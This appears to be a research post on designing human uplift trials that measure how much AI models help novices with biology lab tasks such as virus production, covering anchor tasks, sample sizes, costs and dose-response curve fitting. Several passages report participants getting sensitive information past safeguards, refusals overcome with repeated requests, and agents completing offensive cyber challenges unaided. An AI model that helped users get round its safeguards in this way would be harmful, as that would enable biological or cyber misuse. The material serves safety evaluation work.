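The steps also need to be in the right order. In virus production, 14 participants with models met the success criterion, but only 10 reached the milestone that should have been easier. After the trial, but before learning who was in which arm, the team had lowered the quantity needed for success to a fifth of the original. A pilot would show whether people who succeed also pass the earlier steps.

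### Designing the anchor tasks

An anchor task is a human task that stays identical across every arm, site and wave (round of a repeated trial). It makes human results comparable, as anchor items do for benchmark scores. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of uplift trials. The solutions it collects include standardised task libraries and shared conventions for control arms.

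A reasonable design keeps at least three anchor tasks fixed so that results can be compared across waves. One or two other tasks change between waves and can cover new skills and test possible replacements for the anchors. A new task should run alongside the existing anchors for at least one wave before it becomes an anchor itself.

Difficulty matters most in choosing the core. A task that almost everyone passes, or almost everyone fails, cannot distinguish between models. Cell culture had a useful success rate in the Active Site trial, but such rates are hard to predict. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 58.5% of the control arm would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Designers should therefore pilot the tasks with real novices before fixing the core, and choose tasks with a range of difficulties so that some remain useful as models improve.

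Anchor tasks should also be independent. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and RNA quantification became available late. A model that helped with cell culture could therefore increase success at virus production just by letting more people try it. Every participant should be able to start every anchor task, with the same materials and time limit.

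The conditions around the task must also stay fixed. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to arms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that some studies use such training to reduce differences between participants. If the training improves between waves, measured uplift may rise even if the model stays the same. An improved course should therefore be tested in a separate arm until its effect is known.

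Scoring can follow the Active Site procedure. Two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both arms before measuring them. In later waves, graders of written work should also receive some answers from earlier waves, in random order and without dates. If the old answers get higher scores than they did the first time, the graders have become more lenient.

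The scoring rules should be final before the first wave begins. Hong and colleagues changed criteria for three tasks, including one on the second day. Each change had a practical reason, but similar changes to an anchor task would break the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* rules out changing measures during a study and asks researchers to report both versions if a change is unavoidable.

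The team can report both versions only if it has kept what it measured. It should store written answers, photographs, raw instrument files and any samples that are stable in storage. Live cells change too much to measure again later, so their original records matter more. Stored material also lets researchers correct mistakes, such as the miscoding later found in one Active Site subtask.

### How an anchor task fails

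The most obvious failure is a leak, where participants find the solution online or a newer model has learned it in training. The risk is greatest when a task is hard because it requires knowing a specific answer, such as which pieces of DNA to choose. A leak matters less for a task like cell culture, because instructions are already public and people still have to carry them out. Sites can share the tasks privately and, as Zhang and colleagues did with their benchmarks, give them code names.

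An anchor task can also become too easy. If 90% of the control arm succeeds, even a perfect model can add only ten percentage points, and a better model may appear to give less uplift than its predecessor. Designers should introduce a harder task before this happens, while the old task still measures uplift well enough to link results from the two.

The third failure comes from the control arm. Search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries, so participants "without AI" may get help from a model anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search tab that leaves them out. Neither measure removes web pages written with AI, and search results can also improve for other reasons. Paskov and colleagues list control arms among the problems that standard remedies from other fields don't adequately solve.

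Blocking AI search makes the control arm more comparable to earlier ones but less like everyday internet use. Comparability matters more for a calibration curve, so the main control arm should be as free of AI as possible. A second control group using ordinary search, with AI results left on, would show how much of the measured uplift people could already get without opening a chatbot.

Each wave needs its own control arm because designers can't prevent all these changes. Suppose 40% of the control arm succeeds in the first wave. In the second wave, 50% of the control arm succeeds, compared with 65% of people with a new model. The model adds 15 points over the second control arm, but it would appear to add 25 if it were compared with the first. The other ten points come from better search, more skilled participants or something else that changed between the waves.

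Results from an old control arm, such as Active Site's, can help in planning a new trial. Reusing that arm as the new trial's control would save money, but participants recruited later can differ from the earlier ones in ways that random assignment within the new trial does not correct.

### Linking two waves

Suppose two waves share two core tasks, and each also has one rotating task. The first wave tests model A and the second tests model B. The numbers are invented.

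| Task | Wave 1 control | Wave 1 with A | Wave 2 control | Wave 2 with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 81% |
| Core 2 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Rotating, wave 1 | 50% | 61% | – | – |
| Rotating, wave 2 | – | – | 20% | 31% |
| Average | 47% | 57% | 43% | 56% |

On average, people scored slightly lower with B than with A, but the second wave had a harder rotating task. On the core tasks alone, people averaged 55% with A and 68% with B. That 13-point rise overstates B's advantage, because the control arm also improved, from 45% to 55%. A adds 10 points over its own control arm, and B adds 13.

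Gains in percentage points can still mislead when the two control arms start from different levels. Odds ratios account for this difference, and on both core tasks they are about 1.56 for A and 1.83 for B. If B's odds ratio had been the same in the first wave, B would have raised success from 60% to 73% on the first core task and from 30% to 44% on the second, which can be compared with A's 70% and 40%.

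Researchers can also use the core tasks to place the new rotating task on the old scale. The control arm's log odds of success rose by 0.44 on both core tasks. Subtracting 0.44 from its log odds on the new task gives an expected success rate of about 14% for the first wave's control arm, compared with 50% on the old rotating task.

Agreement between the core tasks is a useful check. If the solution to the first task had leaked and 90% of the second control arm had passed that task, the improvement on it would have been 1.79 instead of 0.44. With only two core tasks, the designer would know that something was wrong but not which task was at fault, and a third core task would usually make that clear.

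Real results would be much noisier. With 75 people in each control arm, the 95% margin of error for the improvement on the first core task would be about ±0.68, which is larger than the improvement itself. Adding core tasks would reduce the error, but by less than if different people did each task, because someone who is good at one task is often good at the others.

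## Choosing models, arms, sample size and budget

A trial can avoid the error added by linking waves if it tests all its models at the same time. The simplest design has one arm for each model and one with only the internet, and researchers randomly assign all participants in a single batch. All arms then have the same search engines, training and graders. Each arm also has a single dose, which it wouldn't if participants could choose among several models.

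### One model per arm

Sharing one control arm across models reduces the number of participants needed. With 75 people per arm, six separate trials need 900 participants, while six model arms and one shared control arm need 525. But the uplift estimates are then no longer independent. If the control arm scores low by chance, every model looks more helpful than it is, although the slope of uplift against benchmark score stays the same.

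A larger control arm reduces this shared error. To compare six models with the control as precisely as possible, the control arm should be about √6 (roughly 2.4) times as large as each model arm. With 525 people, that is about 150 in the control arm and 62 in each model arm. But this takes people from the model arms, which determine the slope, so 105 in the control arm and 70 in each model arm would be a reasonable compromise.

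Merali's two trials come closest to this design. If the 14 arms of the second trial were equal in size, each had about 36 people. Participants practised with their assigned model before the paid task, so they were not still learning to use it during the task.

A series of trials can add new models as they are released, but other conditions may also change between trials. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote protocols and graders counted critical failures, meaning errors that would each make a protocol fail. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. People with Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial, but they could spread their 16 hours of work over four days, while the later groups had only three. The schedule may explain part of the apparent decline from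 Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and the groups were small, with 10 to 12 people each. Including an older model as an arm in each new trial would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of changed conditions.

Participants could also use several models in turn. This needs far fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. If participants' results with two models correlate at 0.5, then 93 people who use both give the same precision as 370 people split between two arms.

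Zhang and colleagues alternated ten participants between having models and not having them, which is reasonable when every question is new. In laboratory work, however, someone who has learned to keep cells alive with a strong model retains that skill after switching to a weak one. Randomising the order balances ordinary practice, but it doesn't remove the extra benefit of having learned from the better model first. Results with the weak model then include that benefit, so the dose-response curve comes out too flat.

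A baseline task without AI, like the one in Merali's trial with translators, is a safer way to account for differences between people. If baseline results correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, adjusting for them reduces the required sample by about a quarter. A short reasoning test may also help, since people in the Active Site control arm with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

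### Where graded models come from

Researchers have four main ways to obtain weaker doses of a model, and each changes something besides capability.

| Source | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | Possibly the developer | Style, tools, image reading, safeguards |
| Smaller siblings | Developer and generation | Speed, breadth of knowledge |
| Checkpoints of one training run | Design and training data | Post-training, unless the developer repeats it |
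| Less reasoning effort | The model itself | Waiting time |

Older models cover the widest range, and some already have results from earlier trials. But almost everything about AI products has improved together, so a biology trial that used only successive flagship models might find that uplift rises with benchmark scores when the real cause was better image reading or a clearer writing style. Merali had the same difficulty in attributing 56% of the yearly time saving among office professionals to training compute and 44% to other progress. The 44% is what remained after subtracting the estimated effect of compute from the total, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

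Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, such as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, avoids some of this because they share a developer and generation. However, a family usually has only two or three sizes, and the smaller models reply faster, which could offset part of their disadvantage.

Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. If each one received the same post-training, they would be the closest equivalent to different doses of the same drug. But outsiders rarely have access to them, and a dose-response curve from one training run might not apply to another company's models.

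Reasoning effort is the cheapest dose to vary. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared seven models on simulated cyberattacks. Each doubling of the computation used while answering improved performance by about the same amount, with no plateau. Biology tasks may behave differently, and more effort doesn't give a model facts it never learned. Participants can also partly make up for a low effort setting by asking again.

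A good series would rely mainly on older models and sibling models, and add one strong model at a reduced reasoning setting. If participants using the strong model at that setting do about as well as those using a different model with the same score, the score is probably a good measure of dose. If they do much better or worse, the score doesn't capture something that matters to users.

### How to space the doses

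Designers should space models by measured capability, not by release date. The best spacing depends on what they want to learn. Suppose the success rate on a task rises linearly from 55% with the weakest model to 69% with the strongest, and 450 people are available for the model arms.

| Placement of the 450 people | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|
| Two models, at the extremes | 87% |
| Six models, evenly spaced | 56% |
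| Two weak, two middling and two strong models | 71% |

These figures use the conventional 5% significance level. Testing only two models, one at each end of the score range, gives the best chance of detecting a slope but can't show whether the relationship is curved. The estimated slope could also be misleading if either model is unusually helpful for its score. Using pairs of models with similar scores reduces power somewhat but shows how much uplift differs between such models.

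That difference limits how much extra participants can reduce the error. Suppose that success rates with equally capable models vary with a standard deviation of five points. Sampling error in a 75-person arm is about 5.6 points, and the two combine to a total error of 7.5. Putting 300 people on the same model reduces the total only to 5.7, because the model itself may be unusual. Splitting the 300 among four models of similar capability reduces the error of their average to 3.8.

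### Access, safeguards and blinding

A developer may retire an older model before the trial ends. Unless the weights are downloadable, the trial team needs the developer to commit to keeping the exact version available throughout the trial and for some time afterwards, so the team can rerun benchmarks. The team should also leave new releases for the next wave, because adding them to an existing arm, as the Active Site trial did, would change that arm's dose.

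Safeguards can distort the curve if they differ between arms. Developers tend to apply the strictest filters to their most capable models, so those models may refuse most often and appear less useful than they are. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In a RAND trial on cyberattacks, by contrast, half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

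If the curve is meant to measure underlying capability, every arm should use a model version without safety filters. Anthropic has used such versions of Claude in its trials on planning weapons acquisition. Its protocol trial may have been less consistent, because the report labels the Mythos Preview arms as having safeguards removed but doesn't say this of the Opus 4.6 arm. If the Opus 4.6 arm kept its safeguards, some of Mythos Preview's lead could reflect fewer refusals. Adding an arm that uses the strongest model with its normal safeguards would show how much uplift they prevent.

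Participants will know whether they have an AI model, but they needn't know which one. The team can give every arm the same plain interface, hide the model's name, instruct the model not to reveal it, and add a short delay to the faster models so that speed is less of a clue. Some participants will still recognise a familiar style, so the exit survey should ask them to guess which model they used. With six models, about one guess in six would be right by chance. If the rate is much higher, expectations could have affected the results, for example if people with an old model gave up sooner.

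Stopping participants from sharing answers is harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the same place may exchange information about the task, and that the control arm can use commercial AI tools after hours. Participants with a weak model could do the same. Sharing answers and using outside tools both make the arms more alike, which flattens the dose-response curve. The Active Site team kept its two arms in separate spaces, blocked messaging apps and prohibited study outside sessions, but seven arms would be harder to separate.

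*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another. In a laboratory, that could mean assigning everyone in a room to the same model. This requires more participants, because people in the same room tend to have similar results. With 25 people per room and a correlation of only 0.02 between results within a room, the sample has to be 1 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.48 times as large as it would be if individuals were randomised.

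### Novices and trained biologists

Better models may help novices and trained biologists by different amounts. A study can measure this by comparing skill tiers, as the RAND trial did in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people three chains of hacking challenges, and half of them had access to AI tools, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, while those in the technical group were 1.4 times as fast.

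These results were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those tasks could not distinguish between the tiers. Novices gained most on the first questions, and the researchers think AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue.

Comparing uplift between tiers takes many more people than measuring uplift in one tier, because it involves four success rates, each with its own error. If success rates are near 50%, detecting a 13-point gap like RAND's with 80% probability requires about 464 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,860 in total.

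Trained biologists are also hard to recruit. The control arm in Anthropic's protocol trial had six people, and *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that some of the company's later evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students according to Gupta and colleagues.

A more realistic design would therefore test every model with novices but only two with trained biologists, one middling and one strong, alongside an expert control arm. The team should randomise separately within each tier so that chance can't put most of the experienced people in one arm. Experts may also need harder tasks, but both tiers should share at least one task. Otherwise, a difference in uplift between tiers could come from the tasks rather than the people.

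### How many people each arm needs

Power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. For two arms with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

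The two *z* values set how strict the test is and how much power it has. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. The squared sum is then about 7.85. For success rates of 55% and 69%, similar to those for cell culture in the Active Site trial, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2139) / 0.14² ≈ 185.

The table adds two rarer outcomes and two stricter standards.

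| Success rates | 80% power, 5% test | 95% power, 5% test | 80% power, 0.5% test | Power with 75 per arm, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 69% | 185 | 306 | 313 | 43% |
| 6% and 12% | 353 | 585 | 599 | 25% |
| 6% and 21% | 78 | 128 | 132 | 79% |

A trial with 75 people per arm can detect a 15-point gain from a low starting rate fairly reliably, but it would miss a doubling from 6% to 12% about three times in four. The formula also slightly underestimates the sample size needed for rare outcomes, because they usually call for an exact test, which requires more people.

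Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because they consider it worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which guards against false alarms. For a safety decision, missing a real effect is usually worse, so extra participants are better used to increase power than to meet a stricter significance level.

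The effect size a trial is designed to detect matters more than either standard. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. If 6% of the control arm succeeds, a trial with about 60 people per arm would have 95% power to detect a fivefold rise to 30%. The same trial would have about a 21% chance of detecting a doubling. For cell culture, a fivefold gain is impossible because more than half of the control arm succeeds.

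Testing six models separately against the control arm also increases the chance of a false positive. The strictest common correction divides the significance level by six, which raises the required sample by about 54%. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on such corrections alone and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. A calibration study can largely avoid the problem by making a single test of the slope its main analysis. With six evenly spaced models, detecting a rise from 55% to 69% with 80% power would require about 133 people per arm.

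### How the Active Site trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues, the Active Site team, based their sample size on their main outcome, the core sequence. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete it. With a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only a benefit, and 90% power, they needed about 75 people per arm.

Only 6.6% of the control arm completed the sequence. A success rate this low reduces power only because models are likely to add fewer points to a task that almost nobody can finish. Tripling the odds of success would raise a rate of 18.8% by about 22 points, but a rate of 6.6% by only 11. If the models had still added 21.6 points, the trial would have had about a 98% chance of detecting the gain.

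The trial by Hong and colleagues had too few participants to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. They calculated afterwards that, at the control rate they observed, it had about 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds and 36% to detect a doubling.

The forecast was easy to get wrong because it required success at three tasks, and an error in the estimate for any one of them carries through to the combined rate. The team estimated each task separately and combined the estimates, assuming a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production. Its estimate for cell culture, 53% in the control arm, was close to the result, but the other two were far too high.

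Outside forecasts would have helped, though not enough. Experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected completion rates of 12% and 27%. With the same test and power, a trial planned on those figures would have needed about 120 people per arm. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A calibration study should also use an anchor task with a moderate success rate as its main outcome, rather than one that depends on several hard tasks in a row.

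### What the arms cost

Righetti's post for METR gives costs of $1.9 million for the Active Site trial and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and estimates $0.4 million for the VCT. The trial looks more expensive once the reuse of benchmarks is counted, but Righetti argues that most benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models beat the experts, which brings the yearly costs closer together.

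A calibration curve needs a new group of people for each model. At the Active Site trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, an arm of 75 costs $0.93 million. Righetti claims that adding another model is simple because most costs are fixed. That holds if participants share a menu of models, since even the 1.4 million tokens of the trial's heaviest user would cost only $70 at $50 per million, the price that *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* gives for a recent Claude model.

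The average probably overstates the cost of expansion, because a larger trial would not have to design its tasks again. Active Site has not published a breakdown, so the lower figures below use my guess of $6,000 for each participant beyond the first 153. A much lower figure would be unrealistic, because each person had 156 hours of sessions, and paying them $20 an hour would cost $3,120 before materials and staff.

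| Design | People | At the average cost | At $6,000 per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | 153 | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Six models and a control, 75 each | 525 | $6.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Two models and a control, 185 each | 555 | $6.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Six models and a control, 185 each | 1,295 | $16.1 million | $8.8 million |
| Six models and a control, 353 each | 2,471 | $30.7 million | $15.8 million |

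Laboratory space could raise the cost again. The Active Site trial ran a morning and an afternoon session, so it needed room for about 77 people at a time. With the same timetable, a trial of 525 people would need room for about 263. A team could rent a much larger laboratory or run the trial with one group after another, but the second option would bring back some of the problems of successive waves.

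### Cheaper designs

Tasks done on a computer make many arms affordable. Merali paid office professionals at most $30 for a task of about 26 minutes, so paying 500 people would cost at most $15,000, excluding grading and recruitment. Biology tasks take longer, but even at an assumed $500 per person, six model arms and a control arm of 75 people each would cost about $260,000.

A mixed design could use those seven arms for the computer tasks and run the laboratory work with only two models and a control. With 185 people in each laboratory arm, the whole study would cost between $4.6 million and $7.2 million. That is slightly more than it would cost with seven laboratory arms of 75 people each, but the power to detect an effect like the one on cell culture would rise from 43% to 80%.

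The saving depends on an assumption that the laboratory part can only partly test. Testing two models there can show whether a gain on computer tasks comes with a gain at the bench, but not whether the two curves have the same shape. The slope from computer tasks may also be too steep for laboratory work, since office professionals gained much less from AI on tasks that required actions outside the chat. Designers should choose the two laboratory models by benchmark score before seeing the computer results. If they picked the models with the best and worst results, part of the gap between them would be due to chance, and the gap would probably shrink in the laboratory.

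Computer tasks can become obsolete quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, a programming agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour with simple prompts and little supervision, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. Once an agent can finish a task alone, a trial mostly measures whether participants let it. Before recruiting anyone, a designer can spend a few dollars running every candidate model on every computer task to see which tasks the models can finish alone.

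Adaptive allocation needs fewer participants because it uses early results to decide which arms later participants join. The team might begin with equal arms, then assign more people to the models where the curve seems to bend or its error is largest. It has to write the allocation rule in advance. It also has to keep recruiting to the control arm throughout, for the same reasons that each wave needs its own control arm.

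Adaptive designs work well for tasks that take hours, but laboratory tasks can take weeks. In the Active Site study, half of the participants with models needed 31 days or more to succeed at cell culture, and the team randomised everyone before the first session. An adaptive version would need several groups in succession. Three eight-week groups would take almost six months, during which new models would appear.

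A simpler adaptation is to change only the sample size. A team could run a first group, count the successes in the control arm and recalculate how many people it needs. If the true completion rate had been 18.8%, as the Active Site team expected, three or fewer successes among 40 control participants would occur only about 4% of the time. At the rate the trial actually found, two or three successes would be typical. The team would probably have discovered the error after a first group of 40 control participants, while it could still recruit more people or choose an easier main outcome.

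## Fitting the curve and stating its error

A trial with several model arms produces one uplift estimate per model. The designer then has to choose a shape for the curve, fit it to those few points and work out how wrong its predictions could be. A convenient measure of uplift for this purpose is the log odds ratio,

*L*(θ) = ln[*p*(θ) / (1 − *p*(θ))] − ln[*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)].

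Here θ is the model's ability, estimated by item response theory or a similar method, and *p* and *p*<sub>0</sub> are again the success rates with the model and in the control arm. An *L* of 0 means no uplift, and an *L* of 0.69 means the model doubles the odds of success. Because *L* can take any value, a curve fitted to it never predicts a success rate above 100%.

### Three possible shapes

The simplest curve is a straight line,

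*L*(θ) = α + βθ.

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e<sup>β</sup>. Success rates still level off as they approach 100%, but the curve has no lower ceiling. *Implementation of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic strategies in early research phases*, a guide for drug developers, notes that linear models assume an unlimited effect, and that data with no visible maximum support using them.

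Drug researchers more often use a curve with a ceiling, the Emax model. *Designs for the simultaneous inference of concentration–response curves* gives its S-shaped version as

*E*(*x*) = *E*<sub>0</sub> + *E*<sub>max</sub> *x*<sup>h</sup> / (*x*<sup>h</sup> + *EC*<sub>50</sub><sup>h</sup>),

where *x* is the drug's concentration, *E*<sub>0</sub> the effect at zero, *E*<sub>max</sub> the most the drug can add, *EC*<sub>50</sub> the concentration that adds half of that, and *h* the steepness. A concentration cannot be negative, but an ability can. Treating ability as the logarithm of a dose solves this, and the formula becomes

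*L*(θ) = *E*<sub>0</sub> + *E*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + e<sup>−h(θ − θ<sub>50</sub>)</sup>).

The ceiling would make sense if something other than advice, such as manual skill, eventually limited novices. If 55% of the control arm succeeded and no model could more than triple the odds of success, the success rate with a model could not exceed 79%.

The third shape has a threshold, θ<sub>T</sub>:

*L*(θ) = α + β max(0, θ − θ<sub>T</sub>).

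All models below the threshold give the same uplift α, which may be zero, and uplift rises only above the threshold. A novice who needs correct advice at several steps in a row might show this pattern, because a model that fails at one step would be little better than no model. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* uses a similar curve for drugs, with a minimum effective dose and a second point beyond which more of the drug adds little.

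The control arm has no benchmark score, so it should not appear on any of these curves as a model of very low ability. *Comparison of hierarchical EMAX and NDLM models in dose-response* (Huang and Gajewski, 2020) addresses the same problem in a trial of oxygen treatment for brain injuries, where standard care had no known dose on the treatment scale. The paper models standard care separately from the seven treatment arms.

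To detect a ceiling, a trial needs at least two strong models that differ in ability but give about the same uplift. To detect a threshold, it needs several weak models with equal uplift and several stronger ones with more. Results from models bunched in the middle will fit all three shapes.

Even well-placed doses may not be enough to fit a curve with a ceiling. Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of the curve, without the steepness parameter, in *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*. With three doses, a best-fitting curve exists only if the average response rises from each dose to the next and rises less steeply between the second and third. Otherwise the fit drifts towards a straight line, a flat line or a sudden step. Software may report this as a computing failure, when in fact no curve of this kind fits the data best. For the hardest cases,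 they propose adding another dose.

Another option is to fix one parameter in advance. *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics* describes an experiment with only four concentrations, too few to estimate the ceiling, midpoint and steepness together. The researchers set the midpoint at 15 micromolar, then repeated the fit with 10 and 25 to check how much the choice mattered. A calibration study could fix the steepness of its curve and repeat the fit with other values in the same way.

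### An invented example with six models

Suppose a trial compares six models with a shared control arm and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Ability | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.82 |

The best-fitting straight line is *L* = 0.29 + 0.23θ. The slope has a standard error of 0.11, and *R*², the share of the variation in uplift that the line explains, is 0.53. Six points leave only four degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.07 to 0.54 and includes zero.

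Now a developer finishes a new model with an ability of 2.0. The line predicts a log odds ratio of 0.76, or an odds ratio of 2.1. The 95% prediction interval is

0.76 ± 2.78 × 0.232 × √(1 + 1/6 + (2.0 − 0.25)²/4.375) = 0.76 ± 0.88.

In this formula, 2.78 is the multiplier for four degrees of freedom, 0.232 is the typical distance of the points from the line, 0.25 is the average ability of the six models, and 4.375 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. As an odds ratio, the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.2. If 55% of the control arm succeeds, the predicted success rate with the new model is 72%, but the data are compatible with any rate from 52% to 86%. The developer could not tell whether the model gives novices no help or removes most of their difficulties.

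The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation leaves out the error in the shared control arm. That error moves all six points up or down together, so it doesn't add to the scatter around the line. With 75 people in the control arm, its standard deviation is about 0.23. Including it widens the interval to roughly 0.8 to 5.8.

The observed scatter of 0.23 in the log odds is about what chance would produce, since sampling error is about 0.24 in an arm of 75 people with a success rate near 63%. These results give no sign that any model is more or less helpful than its ability suggests, but six models are too few to rule out such differences. The 95% upper limit for their standard deviation is about 0.6, enough to make the odds of success with one model nearly twice those with another of equal ability.

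The same six points also fit other shapes.

| Shape | Unexplained sum of squares | Predicted odds ratio at 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Threshold at 0.5, then a rise | 0.22 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Step between 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The step fits best, but its position is an extra parameter chosen to suit the data. A very steep S-curve is almost a step, so the Emax model could fit just as well. Within the range of the six models, the straight line and the threshold curve are never more than 0.19 apart, which is less than the sampling error of one arm, but at an ability of 3.0 their predictions differ by a factor of 1.7. A team with six models should therefore use the straight line for its main analysis, report the other shapes beside it, and avoid predictions far beyond the strongest model it tested.

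### Separating sampling error from real differences

A hierarchical model estimates two kinds of scatter at once. For model *i*, it assumes

*L*<sub>i</sub> = α + βθ<sub>i</sub> + *u*<sub>i</sub>, with *u*<sub>i</sub> ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The term *u*<sub>i</sub> is the model's real distance from the curve, which would remain even if a million people used the model. The standard deviation τ is the typical size of these distances. The results also contain sampling error, which the fit can calculate from the number of people and successes in each arm. Any scatter beyond sampling error must come from the real distances that τ describes.

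The fit then pulls each model's result towards the line by an amount that depends on τ and the sampling error, σ. It keeps a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the result's distance from the line. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.24, that share is 0.04/0.0976 ≈ 41%. In the example, the model with an ability of 0 had a log odds ratio of 0.45, while the line gives 0.29, so its adjusted estimate is 0.36. If τ were zero, the estimate would lie on the line.

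Huang and Gajewski tested a hierarchical Emax model on simulated data in which the four arms with an extra oxygen treatment had a success rate of 78% and the other three had 35%, regardless of dose. They report that its intervals covered all seven observed rates, because the off-curve terms absorbed the effect of the extra treatment. A smoother model that extended the trend from neighbouring doses missed four of the seven. Something similar could happen in a biology trial if some AI models read photographs much better than their benchmark scores suggest. The hierarchical fit would place those models above the curve but wouldn't identify the reason.

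The error of the slope shows why participants can't replace models:

SE(β) ≈ √[(τ² + σ²) / Σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ̄)²],

where θ̄ is the models' average ability. Recruiting more people reduces σ but leaves τ as it is. With τ = 0.2, six arms of 75 people give a standard error of 0.15. Raising each arm to 750 people lowers it to 0.10. Testing twelve models with 75 people each, two at every ability, lowers it to 0.11, almost as far, with 900 people in the model arms instead of 4,500. The 95% interval is even slightly narrower with twelve models, since ten degrees of freedom need a smaller multiplier than four.

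Medical statisticians found the same limit when they combined trials. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports simulations in which a hierarchical fit often failed to reach a solution when there were few trials. When the trials differed little, the fit succeeded in 98% of runs with 50 trials but 44% of runs with ten. The number of patients per trial had no significant effect on the success rate. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, another simulation study, found that ordinary confidence intervals are too short when studies are few and differ widely, and that at least ten studies are needed for reasonable coverage.

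Prediction intervals from few models also need careful wording. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that a 95% interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many repetitions of the whole analysis. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all true effects and a minority cover far less. If many teams each calibrated a benchmark with six models, most would publish intervals that were too wide and a few would publish ones that were much too narrow, and no team could tell from its own data which kind it had. Mátrai and colleagues also warn that an estimate of zero for the real differences probably understates them. In the six-model example, a cautious team would therefore set τ above zero, perhaps using differences seen in earlier trials, and show how its predictions change with other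 values.

When Hong and colleagues tried other versions of their statistical model for the Active Site trial, the pooled estimates changed little but the estimates for individual tasks differed. A calibration study that pools several tasks should likewise trust the common slope more than the slope for any one task.

A fit that includes several waves should compare each model with its own wave's control arm. *Model‐Based Network Meta‐Analysis* does the equivalent for drug trials by fitting one Emax curve to all of them and estimating each trial's placebo response separately.

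### Error in the benchmark score

The fit so far treats each model's ability as known exactly, but a benchmark only estimates it. Some models will score too high by luck and help people less than their scores suggest, while others will score too low and help more. Both errors make the fitted curve flatter than the true one.

Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, describes the size of the effect in medical research, where a single blood test may differ from a patient's usual level. The observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio,

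λ = σ<sub>θ</sub>² / (σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²),

where σ<sub>θ</sub>² is the variance of the true values and σ<sub>e</sub>² is the variance of the measurement error. The rule is exact for a straight line fitted to a continuous outcome. For success-or-failure data, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* says that it holds approximately if the effect is small to moderate or the error is small.

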